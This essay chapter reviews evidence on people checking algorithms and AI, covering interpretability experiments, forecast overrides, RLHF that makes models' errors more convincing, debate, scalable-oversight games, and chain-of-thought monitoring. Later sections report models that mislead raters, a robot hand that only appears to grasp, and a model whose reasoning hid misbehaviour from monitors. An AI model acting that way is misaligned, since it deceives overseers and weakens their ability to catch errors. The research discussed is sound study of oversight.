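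Some reviewers saw a problem but couldn't stop the plan. Keepin writes that many of the scientists in IIASA's program disagreed, some very strongly, with how the team made the scenarios or with the conclusions, but the scenarios still became the centrepiece of the report. The Wallaces obtained RAND's reports in 1973, after the first closures, and could only write and campaign. UPS, by contrast, halted its first routing tests when its own staff found the routes unusable.

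## Experiments and field studies of people checking algorithms

Keepin could find the weak points in IIASA's energy scenarios because he had the numbers behind them. But seeing how a model works doesn't always help people catch its errors. In experiments by researchers at Microsoft, thousands of ordinary people reviewed the output of a far simpler model. Seeing the model's workings didn't help them correct its large mistakes, and in three of four experiments it made them worse at it.

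### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The other used eight inputs, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. About half of the people who got a model could see its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The rest saw only the inputs and the predicted price.

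Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions of the model gave the same rounded price for all but one apartment. Any difference in people's answers therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. About a fifth of them had no model to help them. Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the true price after each guess, and then priced 12 more. The last two had odd layouts: a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, and an invented one with three. Neither version of the model included the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, an omission similar to a missing constraint, so both versions added the full $350,000 for every extra bathroom and overpriced the two apartments.

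The researchers expected people to follow a simple, visible model more closely when it was right, but people didn't. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. If the display made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand. On the two-bathroom apartment, the two groups stayed about equally close to the model's price. Three more experiments followed, each with new participants.

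| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Did people who saw the weights correct large mistakes less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes, for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to the US median | Yes, for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half got a warning about the odd layouts | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

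Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the apartments. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights had the most to read and did worst even on ordinary apartments. In the third, everyone looked at each apartment and named a price before any weights appeared, which may be why the effect vanished.

In the first two experiments, people had to guess what the model would predict, and that guess stayed on the screen while they set their own price. Those who could see the weights guessed the inflated figure more accurately, so the guess may also have pulled their estimates up. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, and people who saw the weights still corrected less, unless a message in red told them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

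This is fairly good evidence for the overload account, but the warning is less useful as a remedy than it looks. It identified the feature that had caused the model's error, and finding that feature is the hard part of the reviewer's job. A program can flag unusual inputs, as the researchers suggest, but nobody would know what to flag in a plan that violates a condition no one has thought of. The researchers also suggest asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the model's. Nobody has to know the fault in advance for this to work, but it works only for tasks a person can do unaided.

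The participants were laypeople who earned a flat fee, and they all used much the same model. An estate agent with her own money at stake might have done better. The weights helped the researchers, who saw from them that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and invented apartments to exploit this. One apartment in the fourth experiment had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the bathrooms alone added $1,050,000 to its predicted price. But someone checking a single output may find the weights only a distraction.

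### The pull of a suggested answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong. The first two apartment experiments contain some evidence of it, because people without a model priced the real two-bathroom apartment more accurately than people with a model. The model's wrong prediction pulled its users' prices towards it, though they corrected part of the error.

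On ordinary apartments, where the model was accurate, the same users relied on it too little. They did better than people without a model, but they would have done better still by copying its prices. They relied on it too much where it was badly wrong, and one would expect both errors from people who can't tell when the model is accurate.

Whether the answer comes from a machine may not matter much. In the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told about 200 people that the predictions came from a human expert, and these people followed them about as closely as others followed the model. Any suggested number may influence people this way. In the detection-rate model, a reviewer who sees the proposed answer first may catch fewer defects than her knowledge of the subject would suggest.

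### Planners who changed sales forecasts

Companies have let people override algorithms for decades. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) covers 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products at four companies (a drug maker, a food maker, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer). At each company, software predicted the next period's sales from past sales. Staff from departments such as marketing and production then met to review the forecasts and could change them, for example because they knew of a coming promotion. The companies had recorded both versions and the actual sales, so the researchers could compare every change with the forecast it replaced.

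The three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. Whether this helped depended mostly on the direction of the change.

| Manufacturers' changes | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 4,013 | 3,392 |
| Average error of the software's forecast | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Average error after the change | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Changes in the wrong direction | 34% | 28% |

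The median error of the raised forecasts fell slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of large overshoots probably caused most of the loss in accuracy. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, blame optimism, which planners may pick up from colleagues in sales and marketing. They also found that planners readily invented explanations for random swings in a sales graph and then adjusted the forecast to fit.

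Large changes improved forecasts more than small ones. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners need a strong reason to risk a large change, whereas many of the small ones did little except take up time. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which used about 80 hours of managers' time. A consultant told the researchers that people in such meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, because they tire and accept the rest with little scrutiny.

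Overall, the manufacturers' changes lowered the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin write that a ban on upward changes would have raised this gain to over 20 points, but that figure seems to be an average over the downward changes alone. Averaged over all 7,405 changes, as the 3.6 points were, the gain would have been about 9 points, more than twice the actual gain.

The retailer's figures look much worse, since upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But its planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than the most likely sales, and calling the result a forecast. The software and its reviewers had different objectives, so many of the apparent errors may have been sensible stock decisions. The retailer also had just four planners for more than 26,000 forecasts a week, which allows about 22 seconds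 per forecast if each planner works 40 hours. They changed only about 8% of the forecasts.

The published version of the study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), reports the same difference between upward and downward changes. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products, and large downward changes again did well. The researchers found little evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to react to irrelevant cues instead. This weakens the usual justification for letting planners change forecasts, which is that they know things the software doesn't.

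### Merchants who kept products on the shelf

Forecasts are unusually easy to score because a company learns what it sold whichever forecast it used. Decisions about which products to stock are harder to score, because when a store drops a product, nobody learns what that product would have earned there.

Counting how often people override an algorithm doesn't tell us whether they were right to do so, either. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, Amazon's warehouse managers repeatedly overrode an AI tool for scheduling staff. They didn't trust it and feared it would leave them with too few people, and they may have been right.

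*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes a randomized trial at a car parts retailer, where a tool picked products to remove from particular stores and merchants could decide to keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the tool in about 15% of the stores, chosen at random, and the merchants in the rest.

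The merchants' overrides lowered profitability by 5.77% overall, but they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. Merchants probably knew things about newer products that the short sales histories didn't yet show. For older products, the tool had plenty of data and the merchants had less to add. The retailer might have done best by allowing overrides only for growing products.

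### Packers who took a bigger box

In the warehouses of the Chinese retail company Alibaba, an algorithm tells workers which items to pack, in what order and in which box. It is designed to waste as little space in the box as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, usually by taking a larger box. These changes used more material and time.

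Sometimes the worker had found a better solution than the algorithm. At other times the instructions were too complicated to follow exactly, or the worker didn't want to follow them. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) cites orders with many items or unusual shapes as examples of packages that cause trouble.

Sun and colleagues built a new version of the algorithm that predicts which packages workers will move to a larger box and prescribes a larger box from the start. To test it, they randomly assigned orders to the old or the new version. For the packages that the new version targeted, workers switched to a larger box than prescribed 23.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% under the old version, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Some of the drop in switching was bound to happen because the new version already prescribed a larger box, so the time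 saved is better evidence that the change helped. Miller reports that the new version could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, even after the cost of bigger boxes.

The old algorithm did not account for how hard a box is to pack, much as the first version of UPS's routing software did not account for how workers loaded the van. The workers' departures from the algorithm's output revealed this gap, although they slowed packing. To learn from overrides in this way, a company has to record them and find out why workers made them. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record their reasons for changing forecasts, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

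### Why good reviewers can make a good algorithm worse

These results make more sense once one counts the sound recommendations that reviewers spoil as well as the bad ones they fix. Suppose a share p of an algorithm's recommendations is bad. Reviewers override a share s of the bad ones, which is their detection rate, and a share f of the sound ones. If every override turns a bad decision into a good one or a good one into a bad one, reviewers improve the total only when

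p·s > (1 − p)·f.

Take reviewers who catch 80% of bad recommendations and wrongly override 10% of sound ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| Bad recommendations in 1,000 | Fixed | Spoiled | Net change in good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 70 | +170 |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | −10 |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | −82 |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row. They help when more than about 11% of recommendations are bad and do harm below that, so reviewers who help at first can start to do harm as the algorithm improves. To keep helping, they would have to override fewer sound recommendations, which is hard if they can't tell when the algorithm is right.

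*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest summary of experiments on the subject, fits this pattern. It pooled more than 300 results from over 100 studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Adding the AI improved the result when people alone outperformed it, but the combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two.

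Vaccaro and colleagues compare the combination of person and system with the better of the two working alone. This is a demanding standard, because a combination can beat people working alone and still fall short of it. An organization may not know in advance whether people or the system will do better at a new task, in which case it can't just choose the better one. The average also covers many kinds of task and system, so it is a poor guide to any particular one.

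The merchants' results follow the same pattern within a single company, if the tool was better at judging old products and the merchants were better at judging growing ones. The 2025 analysis of sales forecasts fits too. Planners' changes helped for barely more than half of the products, as we would expect if planners rarely know more than the algorithm.

### The case for keeping overseers

The calculation above treats all errors as equally serious, but some are far worse than others. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall in *Believing in Analytics* that algorithms tracking competitors' prices once listed a textbook at $23 million. In another case, software priced thousands of products at £0.01, and many small vendors lost up to £100,000.

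Simple rules can produce such a price without any optimizer. Suppose one seller's program always charges 1.25 times its rival's price, and the rival's program always charges 0.99 times the first seller's. Each round multiplies the price by about 1.24, so a $50 book passes $23 million after 62 rounds. Anyone who looked at the listing would see that something was wrong, as Anne Dantzig did with the vinegar, but the programs ran unsupervised.

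Preventing a few disasters of this kind could save more money than many unhelpful overrides lose. Suppose each decision earns £100 and overrides reduce that by 5.77%, as they did at the car parts retailer. Over 17,000 decisions, the overrides would lose about £98,000, so preventing a single £100,000 loss would make up for them. A field trial in which no such disaster comes up will measure the cost of the overrides but not this benefit.

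The studies in this section are therefore better evidence about routine work than about absurd optima. The typical fault in them is a sales forecast that is 30% too high or a box that is awkward to pack. Such faults are far more common than outputs like 500 gallons of vinegar, and harder to see. The three-bathroom apartment comes closest to an absurd output, but even there the model's users could only estimate the price, not reject the output as nonsense. People who are poor at improving ordinary forecasts may still be very good at rejecting a $23 million price for a textbook.

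A company could also let an algorithm set ordinary prices without interference but hold any price above $500 or below £1 until a person approves it. That would avoid most harmful overrides and still stop both pricing failures. But like Dantzig's limit on bouillon cubes, it would catch only the kinds of error that somebody has anticipated.

The Alibaba researchers, whom Miller quotes, also hope that AI will support workers' decisions while leaving room for human judgment and oversight. Their experiment gives a reason to leave that room, since they could improve the algorithm only because workers had been free to depart from it.

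### When oversight becomes an excuse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green objects to relying on overseers whose work nobody has tested. He argues that people don't reliably protect the public from an algorithm's mistakes, so a rule that requires human oversight can do harm by giving officials "a false sense of security". An agency can then adopt an inaccurate or unfair algorithm that it would otherwise have had to defend, and can avoid responsibility for the results by pointing out that a person was in charge.

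Green accepts that oversight might be a reasonable compromise if it worked. His argument depends on how often oversight fails, and the evidence from companies is mixed. Planners who lowered sales forecasts cut the average error from 47% to 27%, but they learned the actual sales within weeks. An official who approves an algorithm's advice to refuse someone a benefit may never find out that the advice was wrong, and so has less chance to learn.

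A bad algorithm isn't acceptable just because reviewers catch most of its errors. Suppose a benefits agency chooses an algorithm that is wrong in 10% of cases over one that is wrong in 2%, because staff will check every case. If they catch 60% of the errors, 4% of cases will still be wrong, twice the better algorithm's error rate without review.

An agency could answer part of Green's objection by measuring its reviewers' detection rate before relying on it. It could mix known bad recommendations in with real ones, then count how many of the bad ones its staff reject and how many sound ones they reject by mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did something similar with their invented apartments. The test would take little time, but it would cover only the faults the agency thought to plant.

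## Experiments on people judging the output of language models

Developers reward language models, the systems behind chatbots, for answers that people like, through a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People who review a model's answers may therefore be judging work that training has already fitted to reviewers like them. George Dantzig's diet program differed in this respect, because nobody rewarded it for producing menus that his wife Anne liked.

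### A robot hand in 2017

An early example of the problem comes from simulated robots, years before chatbots became popular. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach tasks that people can recognize but can't easily define, such as a backflip. A person watched two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A program called a reward model learned to predict these choices. If it gives the clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

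exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)].

A clip that scores one point higher than the other should win 73% of the time. The robot practised to raise its predicted score, while people kept comparing new clips.

People took three to five seconds per comparison and gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did; the reward model evaluated the rest. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

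The post also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Training had kept the movements that raters preferred. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help raters judge depth.

Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new human comparisons during training kept the system from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. This didn't help when a robot hand only appeared to grasp an object, because the raters themselves were mistaken. The researchers fixed this because they had noticed the problem and could give raters a better view. There may be no similar way to help raters see mistakes in a long argument or a computer program.

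### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes language models' errors harder to catch. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

Thirty-five paid evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged answers about the stories, with three minutes for each answer. They could consult the story, but reading it would have taken about 15 minutes. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run the code on tests of their own. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged output from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing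 which version they were looking at.

For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments of similar answers and one that imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they based the reward on passing the two easiest tests from a longer set, because reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

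| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved after training. The students caught about 70% of the faulty programs written before training and 52% of those written after it, although they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540).

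The trained story model invented evidence that sounded more authoritative, and its arguments were no longer self-contradictory. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so reviewers relied more on their own three to five tests. Its faulty programs could pass all of these tests, whereas the earlier model's usually failed the first. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models' errors misled people far less often.

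### A dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs in the training may have caused much of this effect. They explain in their full post for ICLR, a machine learning conference, that the training software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward model was never given the story. Because the language model had no way to work out the correct answer, it could get a higher reward only by sounding right. In their rerun of the original setup, the language model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

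The researchers then repeated the test with general preferences, using a newer model and the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy was still close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text wasn't the only cause of the original decline.

Wen and colleagues defend their setup in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They write that popular training software often cuts long texts short, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long source.

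The critics reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The original verdicts are still good evidence that these outputs misled these reviewers, but weaker evidence about what ordinary RLHF would do. The programming result looks more reliable, although the software truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited answer length, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

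They also don't doubt that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. A milder problem is flattery. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

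### Selection for approval

A simple example shows why an incentive to mislead can do little harm on one task and a lot on another. Suppose a model gives correct answers, obviously wrong ones and convincingly wrong ones, and that reviewers approve 90%, 10% and 80% of them respectively. In each round of training, the new share of each kind is

old share × its approval rate ÷ the average approval rate.

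The table shows two tasks over two rounds. The numbers are invented, and real training changes these shares indirectly, by changing a network's internal settings.

| | Correct | Obviously wrong | Convincingly wrong | Approved | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manageable task, before | 30% | 60% | 10% | 41% | 80% |
| Manageable task, after | 78% | 2% | 20% | 86% | 26% |
| Very hard task, before | 2% | 78% | 20% | 26% | 76% |
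| Very hard task, after | 11% | 5% | 84% | 77% | 24% |

Training on approval is useful on the manageable task, where it more than doubles the share of correct answers. On the very hard task, approval triples but 89% of the answers are still wrong. Cutting the stories short may have made a manageable task impossible, which would explain why restoring them helped so much.

Reviewers detect a smaller share of the defects on both tasks, although they are as skilled as before. Training the planner on their approval leads it to produce more of whatever passes review, including hidden defects. Ordinary review also leaves mostly hidden defects behind, but it doesn't change what the planner produces next.

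Classical solvers were not trained on human judgments. The Dantzigs corrected their model a few times, but the solver was not rewarded for faults that were hard to see. A reward model imitates the reviewer's judgment to score every attempt a language model makes in training, and it scores a convincing fault as highly as real quality.

Drexler's rule of scoring advice by how well it works if people accept it would remove the reward for persuading them. Wen and colleagues could reward correctness because they had the right answers, but developers who want help with a new kind of plan usually don't. The obvious substitute is to reward human approval.

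### AI critics and their false alarms

One remedy is to give reviewers a second model that looks for faults. Wen and colleagues surveyed research on such help in 2024 and found that most studies hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Later studies with planted errors come closer to doing so.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 of the errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, because they often missed different errors.

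All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. A missing constraint, the defect that caused Dantzig so much trouble, is also an omission. Seven cases are too few to prove that AI critics are generally bad at noticing what is absent, but they suggest that adding more critics will help least with missing constraints.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which also add up when several critics review the same paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) counted them by giving AI reviewers 15 unaltered papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, then having a panel judge the reviewers' complaints. The panel judged fewer than 10% of complaints clearly false for six of the nine systems tested on the machine learning papers, and 11.5% to 22.7% for the other three.

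These percentages can be misleading. With more structured instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made 9 false complaints about the machine learning papers instead of 12, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 13% because its total complaints fell from 131 to 69. An author would probably prefer the shorter set, which has fewer false complaints and takes less time to read, unless it leaves out something important.

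Most research papers have real weaknesses, so a critic can easily find one. When faults are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes AI evaluators that monitor a teaching product for problems such as risks to students' safety. At first, only 0.6% of their flags were correct. The team then changed some of the underlying models, relaxed the criteria, and required several runs of an evaluator to agree before it raised a flag. The share of correct flags rose to 49%.

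The evaluators still caught every severe failure in a test set after these changes, but the team had designed those failures to be unambiguous. Relaxed criteria are more likely to let through subtle faults, which that test couldn't measure.

People also have to check the critics. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If every objection reversed a rating, the experts would fix more ratings than they spoiled only when more than about 19% of the ratings were wrong. They also revised their own ratings at similar rates after seeing a correct AI rating (17%) and after seeing a wrong one (21%).

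### Debate and the gap in ability

In a debate, two models argue about an answer in front of a judge who may know less than either. Researchers hope that one debater will expose a false claim that the judge would have missed alone. A debater has to respond to the other side's reply, unlike a critic that lists complaints.

The judge may matter as much as the debaters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the result stated in their title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. A developer who replaces human judges with a small, cheap model may therefore lose much of the benefit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to AI judges. Its judge gives a separate verdict on each debater and can declare both wrong, which is sensible when neither model has solved the problem. The two results don't necessarily conflict,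 since a judge might rarely change a mistaken opinion and still reward the better debater more often.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines what happens as the system under review becomes more capable than its overseer. It models oversight as a contest and uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A player rated d points below an opponent can expect to win a share of the points equal to

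1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

which is 9% for a gap of 400 points. Skill at oversight can differ from general ability, so the researchers measured how one depends on the other in four games between AI models. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if trusted models supervised stronger ones, possibly in several steps, with a total gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | Successful oversight |
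|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, a search for planted flaws in programs | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate does far better than the other games, but the overseer still fails almost half the time, and success falls further with stronger systems. The other results are close to what a chess player with the same disadvantage could expect. These are contests between models under particular rules, so the percentages don't carry over to a manager who checks a delivery plan with an AI critic. The results suggest that the form of the help matters a great deal, and that help that works today may stop working if the planner improves faster than the critic.

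### Two papers that experts rejected

Experts with enough time and knowledge can still recognize bad work from a capable system. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then had researchers who had written those papers review the results. One question was about controlling personality traits in language models, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further credit for experiments.

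The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed earlier research, repaired faults in their computing setup, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. They objected to unjustified choices of data and to conclusions that the evidence didn't support. One agent, for example, made a few failed attempts to detect unreliable predictions from the model's internal workings, then concluded that no such method could work. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called this "a huge leap". A second run on the same question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar faults.

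The agents also had AI critics. One AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but it mixed the serious ones with many minor ones and mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. An outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave this too much weight. The criticism did little good because the agents didn't act on the important objections. They usually added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed a new approach.

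Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell how accurate the AI reviewer was. Both papers were bad, so a program that rejected everything would have done equally well. The same applies to the human reviewers, who also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. Their detailed objections make it hard to dismiss the rejections as prejudice, but two rejections can't show how often such experts would reject good work.

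The reviewers had unusual advantages, having spent months on the same questions and days on each review. Because the reviews took so long, the study covered only two papers. If a review takes two days, an expert who works 200 days a year and does nothing else could review 100 papers a year. One agent that finishes a paper every six days would write about 60 in that time, so she couldn't keep up with two agents.

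Ordinary peer review is cheaper but much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and repeating the process would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted ones. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those that were accepted.

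### Reading the model's written reasoning

Experts might need less time if they could see how a system reached its answer. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read this text or have another program check it for signs of trouble, although nobody can read the model's calculations the way Keepin read IIASA's cost tables.

A language model's chain of thought can reveal things that the answer doesn't, such as an assumption the model made or a check it skipped. But it is a weaker guide than a readable optimization model, whose constraints determine the plan. The chain of thought is more text from the same opaque network, and it may leave out something that influenced the answer.

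In 2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that described models' written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests where OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the company's monitors missed the misbehaviour.

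OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that asked for evasion. It also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules, and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. This is encouraging, but flag counts are hard to interpret when monitoring has become less reliable. If the monitors relied partly on written reasoning, better behaviour and less revealing reasoning would both lower the count. Tests that check what the model did would help separate the two.

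Rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable to a monitor could make the problem worse. Training would then favour acceptable-looking text whether or not the behaviour improved, just as it favoured the robot hand's position in front of the camera. OpenAI says it wants to keep written reasoning useful for monitoring, and that Astra's results show that auditing methods that go beyond it are needed.

One such method is a probe, a small program that looks for signs of a fault in the network's internal numbers. In earlier research, a probe detected faulty programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained a model to write them. Wen and colleagues tried an improved probe on the faulty programs their own model wrote after training on the two easy tests, and the probe did little better than guessing.

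## Tests in which AI systems do the optimizing

Nobody can yet reliably read a neural network's internal numbers, but a network can write things that people can read. A language model can turn a planner's description of a problem into variables, an objective and constraints, write these as code, and pass the code to a standard solver. The solver then finds the best plan, and anyone who distrusts the plan can inspect the equations. This is the use of AI closest to classical operations research, and it has the same weakness. If a constraint is missing or wrong, the solver may still report a plan as optimal.

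### Optimal plans for the wrong problem

Suppose a bakery earns $2 on a loaf and $6 on a cake. A loaf takes one minute of oven time, a cake takes two, and the oven is available for 400 minutes a day. The owner also wants at least twice as many loaves as cakes. If L is the number of loaves and C the number of cakes, the correct model maximizes 2L + 6C while keeping L + 2C ≤ 400 and L ≥ 2C. A language model could easily put the 2 on the wrong variable and write 2L ≥ C, or leave out the owner's requirement altogether.

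| Owner's rule in the model | Loaves | Cakes | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L ≥ 2C (correct) | 200 | 100 | $1,000 |
| 2L ≥ C (reversed) | 80 | 160 | $1,120 |
| Left out | 0 | 200 | $1,200 |

The solver returns "optimal" for all three models, and both faulty models have a higher projected profit than the correct one. The owner would notice a plan with no loaves. The reversed plan looks reasonable until she compares it with her rule, and she might never do that if the plan had thousands of products and dozens of rules.

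*SemOPT* (2026), which proposes a way to repair such models, classes this as a semantic error. In a syntactic error, the code crashes or the solver finds no plan that meets the constraints, and a program can send the resulting message back to the language model for another try. But only 21–31% of failures are pure coding errors that this feedback can fix, according to *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey of the field. In the other failures, the code runs without errors but solves the wrong problem.

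Accuracy is close to the maximum on simple benchmarks but can fall sharply on harder ones. In what the survey calls compositional scenarios, the solver found a feasible plan for 91.1% of the code DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote, but only 0.5% of DeepSeek's formulations were correct. *NLData2Opt* (2026), which tests language models that must also work out an optimization model's numbers from data, likewise found that the generated code compiled more often than it gave the right objective value.

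For *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026), researchers examined by hand 750 cases in which a language model's program returned a solution that a reference model ruled out. In every case, the language model had mistranslated the problem's text. The cases came from the twelve problems with the most such solutions, so they don't show how common these errors are in general. When the language models wrote their own search procedures instead of using a solver, they also returned solutions that were allowed but not the best. A solver avoids this second kind of error because it either proves that its answer is the best or runs out of time, but it can't check whether the equations match the text.

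### Errors in the answer keys

Benchmarks often don't check the equations either. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) passes a model if its best objective value differs from the reference value by less than a millionth. A wrong model can pass this test. If the bakery's cakes earned $3 instead of $6, loaves would earn more than cakes per minute of oven time, and all three models would give the same plan of 400 loaves and no cakes, for a profit of $800. All three would pass, although two are faulty and would give bad plans if the profit on cakes rose.

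*Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026), which tests another repair method, warns that a correct outcome doesn't prove a model is faithful. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) deals with this by scoring the variables, constraints, objective and solution separately. Separate scoring would expose the bakery's reversed rule, but it takes more work, and the researchers validated it on only four problems.

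The reference answers can also be wrong. IndustryOR is a set of 100 questions based on real industrial problems. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) found errors in 54% of it, and error rates above 15% in all but one of the other benchmarks it examined. *OptiMind* (2025) found errors in 50% of IndustryOR and 41% of a second set, OptMATH. Some questions lacked data or were ambiguous, some had no feasible plan, and some had the wrong answer in the key. A system that modelled every problem perfectly might therefore score little more than 50% on the original IndustryOR.

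The OptiMind team needed a month to clean its benchmarks, with operations research faculty and PhD students going over each one four times. The team also found five remaining problems in a version of IndustryOR that another team had already cleaned. So experts can find these faults, but the work is slow, and one careful review can miss some.

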